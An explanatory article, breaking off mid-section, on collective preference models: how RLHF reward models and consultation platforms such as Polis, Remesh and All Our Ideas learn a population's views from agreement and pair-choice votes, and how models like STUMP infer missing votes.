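# Collective preference models: learning a population's preferences from many raters' votes on statements

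## What is a collective preference model, and why not rely on one annotator's judgment?

A collective preference model is a statistical model that learns from many people's votes on short written statements. It predicts how a person, a group or a whole population would judge other statements, including ones that none of them has seen. A statement can be an opinion, a proposed rule or a candidate answer to a question. A rater votes by agreeing or disagreeing with one statement, or by picking the better of two. A rater is anyone whose votes go into the model, from a paid annotator to a citizen in a public consultation.

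Organisers of large online consultations use collective preference models to learn how thousands of people stand on thousands of proposals when each person has time to read perhaps twenty. AI developers need such models because they train chatbots on people's preferences, which differ, and the usual training method does not account for those differences.

### How preference training works

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially useful. To make it useful, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind of answer people pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first teach the model to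 follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those choices. Last, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the answers that scored high.

The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs for some 33,000 prompts (a prompt is what the user types). The final step used about 31,000 prompts and no human judgments, because the reward model scored the outputs instead of the contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

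A reward model needs some link between scores and votes, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was.

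RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. According to Lambert, preference training now largely handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. There is no answer key for these, and one would expect raters to differ on them.

### Two populations behind one score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a twelve-year-old should have a smartphone. Answer A says yes, with limits, and answer B says to wait a few years. A hundred raters compare the two, and 60 choose A. From that split, the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 points higher than B.

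Two different populations could have produced this split. In one, 60 people firmly believe that children of that age should have phones and 40 firmly believe the opposite. In the other, all 100 prefer answer A, but they are working fast and each of them hits the wrong button 40% of the time. The pooled data and the gap are the same in both cases, but the right response is different. If the raters are careless, a developer should ignore the 40 votes for B and serve everybody A, but doing so when the raters are divided would override the beliefs of 40 people.

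Measuring how often raters agree with one another can't distinguish the two populations, because in both, two raters drawn at random give the same answer about 52% of the time. Asking the same person twice would help, since a convinced rater repeats the vote every time, while a careless one repeats it only about half the time. Looking at a rater's other votes would also help, since people who dissent out of conviction tend to dissent together on related questions. Both checks require a record of who cast which vote, which standard preference training discards.

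Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the votes but does not reach the reward model, such as a rater's identity or a lapse of attention. They represent both with the same unobserved variable. They also proved that training on such data ranks texts by the Borda count, an old voting rule, so a developer who pools votes has chosen an election method, even if unintentionally. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard interpretation of the data, which instead treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

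Much of the disagreement in real data is probably noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment, found significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. The researchers' own choices matched those of the hired labellers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, against 25% for random guessing. Many of those comparisons were between similar texts, where disagreement is unlikely to reflect different values. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put agreement between contractors at about 73%. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so InstructGPT relied on one annotator's judgment for each of these, and nobody can find out whether the other contractors would have disagreed.

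A small team is easier to instruct, and Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the resulting model about as much as those who had. One careful rater may be enough to judge whether a summary is clear or an answer follows the instructions. But on the smartphone question, a second rater with a different background gives a different answer, not a correction of the first, and a developer who asked only one of them would never learn of the other answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) adds that even on questions of fact, the more varied the people asked, the less likely it is that all of them miss something important.

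### The vote matrix

The remedy starts with a vote matrix, a table with a row for each rater and a column for each statement. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) marks a cell +1 if the rater supports the statement and −1 if the rater opposes it, and leaves it blank if the rater never voted on it. Vote inference is the task of predicting the missing votes without changing the real ones.

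Most cells are blank. The counts below come from the consultations that Lequeu and colleagues collected. The last column is the number of votes divided by the number of cells.

| Consultation | Raters | Statements | Votes | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German debate on taxation | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | about 62% |
| Taiwan's Uber regulation | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | about 13% |
| US campus protests | 309 | 1,020 | 6,066 | about 2% |
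| Future of Europe | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | about 0.4% |

In the European consultation, the average rater voted on about 16 of 4,366 statements. More effort would not close the gap, because every new participant can add statements as well as votes. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that if every human being contributed one statement and then did nothing but vote for a year, at ten seconds a vote, they would fill 0.04% of the table.

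An agreement vote fills one cell of the matrix, so it measures a rater's support for a statement by itself. A pair-choice vote measures order, because it records which of two cells in the same row would be higher without filling either one. The comparisons in RLHF are also pair-choice votes, but they aren't labeled by rater.

### Where the idea came from

According to Konya and colleagues, three consultation platforms appeared in the early 2010s: All Our Ideas, which collects pair-choice votes, Polis, which collects agreement votes, and Remesh, which collects both. In 2015 three Taiwanese ministries asked vTaiwan, a public consultation project, to address the dispute over Uber. Participants on Polis first split into two opposed camps, but some statements later won support from both. Audrey Tang, who led the process, took those statements into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers that ended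 in new regulations. The United Nations used Remesh in Libya during the ceasefire negotiations of 2020. A ceasefire came a week after the first dialogue, but this is weak evidence that the dialogue contributed much to it, and the lead author of this account works at Remesh.

Preference training developed separately. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarization, and later on following general instructions. ChatGPT's success made it famous. Researchers treated the raters as workers rather than as voters.

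The two lines of work came together around 2022. In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues began with the platforms' problem that nobody can ask every person about everything, and named the alignment of advanced AI as one place where it arises. Their model, STUMP, combined a language model, which represents the content of the statements, with latent factors, a few numbers learned for each rater. By 2023 Anthropic was exploring the use of Polis to steer a chatbot's behaviour, and one of Polis's founders was advising OpenAI on deliberation at scale.

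### One score, many scores or a distribution

A collective preference model can give its answer in three forms. The simplest is one score for everybody, which is the only form an ordinary reward model provides. For the smartphone question, this form shows answer A ahead by 0.41 points.

A model can also produce a score for each person or group if it has some information about who is judging. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a reward model that takes a question, one person's written opinion and a candidate consensus text, and scores the text from that person's point of view. A perfect model of this kind would score A higher for 60 people and B higher for 40 in the divided population, and A higher for all 100 in the careless population.

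The third form is a distribution of opinion, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. Remesh reports its results this way, as the percentage of participants who agree with each statement, overall and by segment. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a related method for language models, in which a reward model gives each text a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on a mixture of two sets of votes, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The model's uncertainty rose where the two goals conflicted, although the data didn't show which set each vote came from. That is useful, but the votes are still anonymous. A wide range is a sign that something unseen affected the votes, which could as easily be the raters' carelessness as their convictions.

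The three forms differ in how much information they contain. Counting the predictions for each person gives the distribution, and summarizing the distribution gives a single figure, but neither step can be reversed.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Knowing how opinion divides does not settle what a chatbot should say to the parent. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems take account of many people's differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a system could do this.

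An Overton-pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The parent would hear the case for a phone now and the case for waiting. One danger is false balance, where a fringe view gets equal weight. Somebody also has to decide which views count as reasonable.

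A steerable system faithfully adopts one perspective on request, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. A parent who wants advice in line with a certain religious tradition would get it. Somebody has to decide which perspectives the system offers, and a perspective defined too broadly becomes a stereotype.

A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as the population would. Asked a hundred times, it would recommend the phone about 60 times. Researchers want this from a simulated opinion survey, but it seems an odd way to advise one parent, who would in effect get a weighted coin toss. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that such a system would often express a harmful opinion if many people held it, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

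*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field by these definitions, and lists personalised reward models among the methods for steering a system to a person or group. Work on Overton pluralism has moved from combining several models to training one. In an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, a base model queried a set of community-specific models and another model summarised the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

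Each kind requires different things of the votes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of support when using polls to define an Overton window, and only votes on a statement by itself can show whether it has that support. Steering to a group requires knowing which rows of the matrix belong to it. Matching a distribution requires raters who resemble the population, and 40 contractors hired for their performance on a screening test don't meet that requirement.

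## What do agreement votes and pair-choice votes each record?

The Remesh platform collects both kinds of vote in a single round, which makes them easy to compare. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh to draft guidelines for AI assistants with members of the American public. In one round, 273 people answered an open question about how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or the subject is widely debated.

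Each participant first writes a reply in their own words. Remesh then picks other people's replies at random and shows them in two exercises. In one, the participant sees a single reply and marks "agree" or "disagree". In the other, the participant sees two replies and picks the better one. Everyone votes anonymously.

Voting in live sessions is quick. Remesh's *How many votes were cast on an each response?*, a help page for organisers, gives 15 to 20 exercises per person as the expected number for a two-minute question. Participants may spend the first 80% of that time writing. A slow writer who had only the remaining 24 seconds to vote would get under two seconds per exercise. Self-paced sessions are less hurried, and each new participant completes ten exercises once enough votes are in.

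After a live round, participants learn what share of the group agrees with their reply and see a sample of other replies. The moderator sees the results for each demographic group and can ask a follow-up question. People in a self-paced session don't get this feedback and vote only on replies from earlier participants.

Polis and wiki surveys each use half of this procedure. On Polis, participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. In a pairwise wiki survey, participants only compare ideas in pairs. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe one that the New York City Mayor's Office ran on the researchers' website, All Our Ideas, to collect proposals for a greener city. Visitors saw two ideas at a time, such as opening schoolyards as public playgrounds and planting trees where asthma is common, and chose one or clicked "I can't decide". They could continue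 for as long as they liked. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses.

### Threshold, order and strength

Suppose five parents judge three candidate answers to the question "Should a twelve-year-old have a smartphone?", and each parent's opinion of each answer is a number. A parent finds an answer acceptable if that number is above zero.

| Parent | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Agrees with | Order in pair choices |
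|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | −1 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Chloe | −1 | −2 | −4 | none | A, B, C |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | −1 | A, B | B, A, C |
| Eve | 20 | 10 | −10 | A, B | A, B, C |

Ana and Dan cast the same agreement votes, although they want different answers. Ana, Ben and Chloe make the same pair choices, although Ben would be happy with any of the answers and Chloe with none. Ana and Eve cast the same votes of both kinds, so neither kind shows that Eve cares far more.

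Pair choices depend only on the differences between a person's scores. Salganik and Levy therefore had to fix one idea's average appeal at zero to get a usable answer from their statistical model. They report each idea's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average idea gets 50 whether New Yorkers love all the ideas or dislike them all.

Reward models trained on comparisons have the same gap. When both answers are bad, the rater still has to choose one, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The scores can rank answers for the parent, but they have no threshold above which an answer is good enough.

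Remesh's *Percent Agree* explains how the platform combines the two kinds of vote. Agreement votes define the zero point of each participant's scores, with replies they agree with scoring above zero and replies they disagree with scoring below. Pair choices then move the scores up or down. After a model fills in the missing scores, the platform reports the percentage of participants whose score for the reply is above zero.

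Strength of feeling is harder to recover. In principle, it affects how consistently people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana, with a gap of one point, would sometimes pick B over A, while Eve, with a gap of ten, almost never would. But measuring consistency requires asking people the same question repeatedly, which Salganik and Levy list as a test for future research. Even then, a careless person with strong views can produce the same mixture of votes as a careful person with mild ones. This is a problem for a city with a limited budget, because it would like to know which of the approved projects people would be most upset to lose.

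### People who agree with everything

In the vaccine round, 55% of participants agreed that the AI should give people all the available information and refer them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Another statement, that the AI should avoid the topic altogether and leave it to professionals, also got 55% agreement. At least about a tenth of participants must therefore have been counted as agreeing with both. Some of this overlap may come from the model that estimates missing votes, but some participants may also have clicked "agree" on anything that sounded sensible.

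One remedy is to estimate how agreeable each person is. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, did this in dialogues with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They borrowed a model from Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that adds crowd-written context to posts. With "agree" coded as 1 and "disagree" as −1, it predicts the vote of person p on statement s as

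vote(s, p) ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is this person's tendency to agree with any statement, and i_s is the general appeal of this statement. The last term measures how well the person's position matches the statement's along the main lines of division. If i_p is high, the model already predicts an "agree", so an "agree" vote from this person does little to raise i_s.

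Pair choices need no correction for i_p, because it applies to both statements and cancels out. Salganik and Levy count this among the advantages of comparisons, since respondents have to set priorities and can't just like everything equally. But a high i_p can reflect sincere approval. Ben approves of all three answers and means it, so discounting his votes because he approves so often loses information about what he would accept.

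### Who writes the statements

On all three platforms, participants write at least some of the statements. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, calls this "generative voting" because the same people supply both the votes and the statements.

Salganik and Levy cite an old survey experiment on what people value in a job. Virtually everyone picked one of five answers when the researchers offered them, but nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five when the question was open-ended. Because people mostly choose from the list they are given, the results don't show that anything is missing from it.

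A wiki survey needs some "seed" ideas so that the first visitor has something to compare. The New York officials began with 25 of their own, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ran a similar survey on education, began with 60. Participants proposed hundreds more, and in both surveys they wrote most of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

| Wiki survey | Seed ideas | Ideas proposed by participants | Proposals admitted | Participants' ideas in the top ten |
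|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 25 | 464 | 244 | 8 |
| OECD | 60 | 534 | 231 | 7 |

The participants' ideas scored lower on average than the seed ideas, but they were far more numerous and more varied, so they included most of the best entries and some of the worst. Some of the winners were new to the officials, such as connecting ships in port to the electricity grid so that they don't idle. Others were familiar goals in blunter language. The top idea in New York was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking in its watershed, whereas the Mayor's Office would have written about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking.

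The organisers rejected about half of the proposals as inappropriate or duplicates. (Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution for its chatbot also used seed statements and moderation.) Most of these decisions may have been sensible, but they are hard to check from the results because rejected ideas get no votes. Whoever words the question has similar power. For the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, a group with members from every side reviewed the questions until it found them acceptable.

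Participants also write messier statements than survey professionals do. In those dialogues, several statements often repeated one idea, and a single statement sometimes contained several ideas. A "disagree" vote on a statement with two parts could be an objection to either part.

### Which statements each rater sees

A statement added late has less time to collect votes. If a wiki survey drew its pairs purely at random, the participants' ideas, which are the reason for running such a survey, would end up with fewer votes and less precise scores than the seed ideas. All Our Ideas therefore favours pairs with few votes. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on it so far, so a new pair is ten times as likely to come up as one with nine votes. The system caps this chance at about 5% so that no pair appears constantly.

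Pair-choice votes are spread thinly because there are so many possible pairs. The 269 ideas active at the end of the New York survey form 36,046 pairs, and Salganik and Levy had 26,604 usable votes on them, or fewer than one per pair on average. Agreement votes are spread less thinly because each is on a single statement. In each run of the process that produced the AI guidelines, participants wrote around 5,000 replies and cast nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 per reply.

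Platforms also differ in how many votes they seek from each person. Remesh aims for a similar number from everybody, while a wiki survey lets visitors cast as many or as few as they like. Had Salganik and Levy kept exactly ten responses from each person who gave at least ten, and none from anyone else, they would have lost about 75% of the data. But keeping all the responses lets the most active voters dominate. In the simple formula behind the live scores on All Our Ideas, somebody who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of somebody who votes once. For the final analysis, Salganik and Levy used a slower model that estimates each person's opinions separately. Its scores correlated with the simple ones at about 0.95, so the imbalance had little effect on the scores in these two surveys.

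Letting the platform choose what people see also makes cheating harder, since a campaigner can't go straight to a favourite idea and vote for it. In an earlier survey, one visitor got around this by clicking "I can't decide" until their preferred idea came up. Salganik and Levy now exclude every vote that immediately follows an "I can't decide", even though this discards some honest votes.

### What a pass means

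About 10% of the responses in the New York survey were "I can't decide", and the statistical model leaves them out. Such a response, like a pass on Polis, could come from someone who is torn, doesn't care, didn't understand a statement, or objects to its wording. Remesh has no such option, so all of these people must agree or disagree, and some of their votes are presumably close to random.

Analysts often discard passes. Lequeu and colleagues did so to make data from different platforms comparable, which is reasonable for that purpose. But discarding a pass leaves a blank cell in the vote matrix. Vote inference fills blank cells with support or opposition, so it assigns a side to someone who saw the statement and deliberately declined to take one.

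### When the candidate answers are too alike

For AI training, the statements are usually answers that a language model wrote, and raters only choose among them. This works badly if the answers are similar. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One rater would like an answer that draws on faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, the first rater can only vote on the phrasing, and more votes of this kind won't reveal that this rater wanted an answer that draws on faith.

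Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious this problem is. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers to each. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

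Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include individual autonomy and tolerance. People in each of the five countries differed widely on both dimensions, but the countries looked much alike, so most of the disagreement on these everyday requests was between people in the same country.

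The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. Nearly all the English answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of the human preference scores fell. Some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Sampling four answers from one model, the usual way of preparing a comparison, produced at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time.

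The 41% probably understates how many people the models' usual answers suit, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose the default Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues had a fair reason to exclude these choices, since the default usually duplicated one side's values and made the options lopsided. With these choices included, preferences lean towards self-expression, although a substantial minority in each country remains on the survival side.

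The researchers tested whether training could overcome the sameness, using requests from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people judged chatbot answers. They prepared the candidate answers in three ways: four separate samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or four answers that one Llama model wrote together after being told to represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always picked the answer closest to a given value. The researchers trained models on these choices and measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original did, with 50% meaning that training had no effect.

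These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

| Value to learn | One model, separate samples | 21 models | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

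Asking one model for diverse answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models, presumably because the 21 were so similar. Across both models and all three fine-tuning methods, results ranged from 43% to 68% with ordinary candidates and from 55% to 96% with diverse ones. Results were less reliable when a model was shown ten examples but not retrained. With that method, the smaller model scored 43% on survival values with diverse candidates and 49% with the answers from 21 models.

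GPT-4o made the choices in this experiment instead of human raters. It agreed with hand-made labels only 78% to 86% of the time, so small differences mean little. But the experiment needed a rater that applied the same value throughout, and GPT-4o did this more consistently than any human would. The models still learned little when the candidates were alike, which is strong evidence that this similarity was the problem. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it on only two dimensions of value.

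They used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the rater chose the best of four answers, which gives three pair-choice votes but doesn't rank the three losing answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was the default Llama answer. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling.

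Community Alignment also links each vote to a rater, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM and Anthropic's earlier public dataset have one rater per prompt. A researcher can therefore look for patterns that distinguish votes made with conviction from careless ones. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing.

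Zhang and colleagues had Llama write the preset shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could bring up politics or religion in their own prompts, but a prompt written by one rater doesn't normally get ten judges. The dataset therefore best covers disagreements about subjects like travel, career advice and writing, and has much less on the subjects that divide people most.

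## How does a model predict the votes that nobody cast?

If a consultation platform counts only the votes people cast and ignores the blank cells of the vote matrix, its tally is skewed toward the views of groups that vote more. Suppose half the participants are under 30 and agree with a statement, the other half are older and disagree, and the younger half are three times as likely to have voted on it. The tally would show 75% support, although true support is 50%. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives such skewed tallies as one reason to predict how each person would have voted.

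A model can predict missing votes because a person's votes on different statements are related. Someone who wants schools to lock phones away probably also wants children to get their first phone later. Film and shopping sites use the same kind of pattern to recommend products. A program can also compare the meaning of a new statement with the meanings of those a person has already judged. The simplest methods use only the votes, and most of the newer ones also use the text.

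### Averages and lookalikes

In this small example, four parents have voted on four statements, with +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree". Hana hasn't voted on the last one.

| Parent | Lock phones away in school | Wait until fourteen for a phone | A phone keeps a child safe | No need to wait until fourteen for a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gus | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
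| Hana | +1 | +1 | −1 | blank |
| Ivan | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Polis fills a blank cell with the statement's average vote. The other three votes average +0.33, so Polis treats Hana as mildly supporting a statement that she almost certainly opposes.

Polis fills in missing votes mainly to draw a map of opinion. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), it then reduces the vote matrix to two dimensions, so that each participant becomes a point on the map. The reduction uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people differ most. Polis then groups participants who are close together. The paper also points out that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data.

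People applied this technique to opinions long before Polis. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace it to the late 1970s, when Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale. One of the main directions in those ratings seemed to run from duty to pleasure.

Filling blanks with averages has the advantage of preserving each statement's average. For the same reason, it can't correct a lopsided tally. In the example of the two age groups, every blank cell gets the value for 75% support, so the total stays at 75%. The method also makes participants who cast few votes look moderate. Someone who voted on two statements out of twenty, both times with one camp, is assigned the average opinion on the other eighteen. Unless the platform corrects for this, that person appears near the middle of the map, far from people with the same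 views who voted more.

A better guess for Hana is Fay's vote, −1, because the two agreed on all three statements they both voted on. In practice, a program averages the votes of many raters, giving more weight to those whose votes match Hana's more closely. It can also compare statements (columns) instead of raters (rows). Everyone who voted on both statements about waiting until fourteen took opposite sides on them, so Hana's support for the first also suggests −1 on the second. Engineers call both methods collaborative filtering.

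Collaborative filtering needs raters who have voted on the same statements. If everyone in the consultation on the future of Europe had received their 16 or so statements at random, only about 6% of pairs of raters would share even one. A given rater would share two or more with only about 100 of the other 54,000, and agreeing on two statements is weak evidence of agreeing on the rest. Even so, Lequeu and colleagues compared methods on 14 consultations and found that collaborative filtering predicted individual votes impressively well for a method that involves no training, although it did badly at preserving group opinion.

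Another simple method copies the rater's own vote on the most similar statement. Similarity is usually measured with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists. This method works even for a statement with no votes, but it can fail badly. The closest text to "No need to wait until fourteen for a phone" is very likely "Wait until fourteen for a phone". Hana agrees with the second statement, so the method would predict that she supports both.

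### Latent factors

The four parents' votes follow a single pattern. Each parent and each statement gets a number for how strict they are about phones. Fay, Hana and the first two statements get 1, and Gus, Ivan and the last two statements get −1. Multiplying a parent's number by a statement's number reproduces every recorded vote, and for the blank cell it gives 1 × −1 = −1.

These numbers are latent factors. Nobody supplies them or says what they stand for. A training program starts with random numbers for every rater and every statement and adjusts them to fit the recorded votes. One factor might turn out to track strictness about phones, and another trust in schools. With several factors, the program multiplies each of the rater's numbers by the statement's matching number and adds up the products. This sum is called the inner product and is written u · s, where u is the rater's list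 of numbers and s is the statement's.

The method works only if a few factors account for most of the differences between people. With a thousand raters, a thousand statements and five factors, a model has to learn 10,000 numbers to fill a million cells. If each person's opinions were unrelated to one another, no amount of training would let the model predict a missing vote.

An earlier Remesh model used a close relative of this method called matrix completion. Bilich, Masood and colleagues developed it with the United Nations for live dialogues with people in conflict zones (*Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, 2023). They limited the combined strength of all the patterns in the table (the "nuclear norm") instead of choosing the number of factors in advance. Under this limit, training keeps the strong patterns and drops most of the weak ones.

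The model learns from both kinds of vote. Write m_ij for how much rater i likes statement j, b_i for the rater's general readiness to agree (which cancels out of pair choices), and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. Then

P(i agrees with j) = σ(m_ij + b_i)

P(i prefers j to k) = σ(m_ij − m_ik)

Bilich and colleagues tested this on about 110 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers answered questions about their lives and work, then voted on one another's answers. Each question took about four minutes and produced on average 136 answers, 1,537 agreement votes and 1,453 pair-choice votes. The researchers hid some agreement votes, trained the model on the rest and checked its predictions against the hidden ones. Accuracy rose with the number of votes per person and levelled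 off at 70–80% after about 15 votes. For a fixed number of votes, an equal mix of the two kinds gave close to the best accuracy, even though the test involved only agreement votes. Knowing which of two answers a person prefers evidently helps the model estimate that person's opinions in general.

The model also estimates its uncertainty about the share of participants who agree with each answer. At 15 votes per person, the standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points. An answer gets only about six agreement votes at that rate, and a plain count of six votes on an evenly divided question has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Most of the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions about patterns of opinion, so the estimated uncertainty is too small if those assumptions are wrong. Bilich and colleagues also computed the same model's uncertainty with a slower method, which took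 between 6 and 31 minutes instead of about ten seconds. The two results were close, so the fast calculation appears sound, but this check can't detect a fault in the model itself. A year later, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* still listed margins of error for results with inferred votes as an unsolved problem.

### STUMP

Latent factors alone can't predict votes on a new statement, because the model learns a statement's factors from the votes cast on it. In a live dialogue, where every participant adds an answer within a minute or two, nearly all the statements are new.

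Remesh's STUMP model computes a statement's factors from its text instead. Lequeu and colleagues tested a slightly simplified version, which works like this:

1. A language model turns the statement into an embedding e, with several hundred numbers.
2. A table of learned weights W, called a projection, condenses these into a handful of numbers, written Wᵀe. They give the statement's position on the dimensions that matter for predicting votes.
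3. Each rater gets an equally short list of numbers u, which starts out random.
4. The inner product u · Wᵀe is the statement's utility for that rater, and the predicted chance of agreement is σ(u · Wᵀe).
5. Training adjusts W and every rater's u to fit the recorded votes.

For example, a two-factor model might have a rater with u = (1.0, −0.5) and two statements with projected positions (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, −1.0).

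First statement: 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) = 65%

Second statement: 1.0 × 0.2 + (−0.5) × (−1.0) = 0.7, and σ(0.7) = 67%

The model predicts that this rater will agree with both statements. The predicted agreement comes almost entirely from the first factor for the first statement, and mostly from the second factor for the second.

The same method works for pair choices. Konya and colleagues explain in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that Remesh asks for equal numbers of agreement votes and pair choices and trains its model on all of them. If STUMP treats a pair choice as the earlier Remesh model did, the chance that this rater prefers the first statement is σ(0.6 − 0.7), or 48%. Lequeu and colleagues left pair choices out of their version because only Remesh collects them alongside agreement votes. They also left out a second projection, which adapts the original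 STUMP to the context of each consultation.

W is the same for all statements. If an embedding has 768 numbers and the model has ten factors, W contains 7,680 weights, whether people write a hundred statements or a hundred thousand. The model can therefore place a statement as soon as somebody writes it. What it learns in one consultation can also help in another, and Konya and colleagues designed STUMP to carry learning across groups of participants, subjects and languages. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system*, a page for customers, similarly describes the current product as a model that learns from people's votes and the meaning of each response.

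Predicting votes is harder for a new rater than for a new statement. The model learns the numbers in u from that person's votes, and before the first vote they are random. Lequeu and colleagues tried initializing each rater's numbers from the embeddings of the statements the person had voted on, but this didn't improve the results.

Revel and Pénigaud give STUMP's reported accuracy as 75–80%. How good this is depends on how the votes in a consultation are split. If 80% of all votes are "agree", a program that always predicts "agree" is right 80% of the time without learning anything about the raters. Lequeu and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "agree" votes predicted correctly and the share of "disagree" votes predicted correctly. Always predicting "agree" scores 50% on this measure. In their comparison, a neural network that treats the matrix as a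 web of links between raters and statements had the highest balanced accuracy. STUMP scored slightly lower but distorted group opinion much less.

### How many votes does each person need?

The main claim for STUMP concerns efficiency. If N raters and K statements make up the matrix and people cast n votes in total, Konya and colleagues define data efficiency as

NK / n

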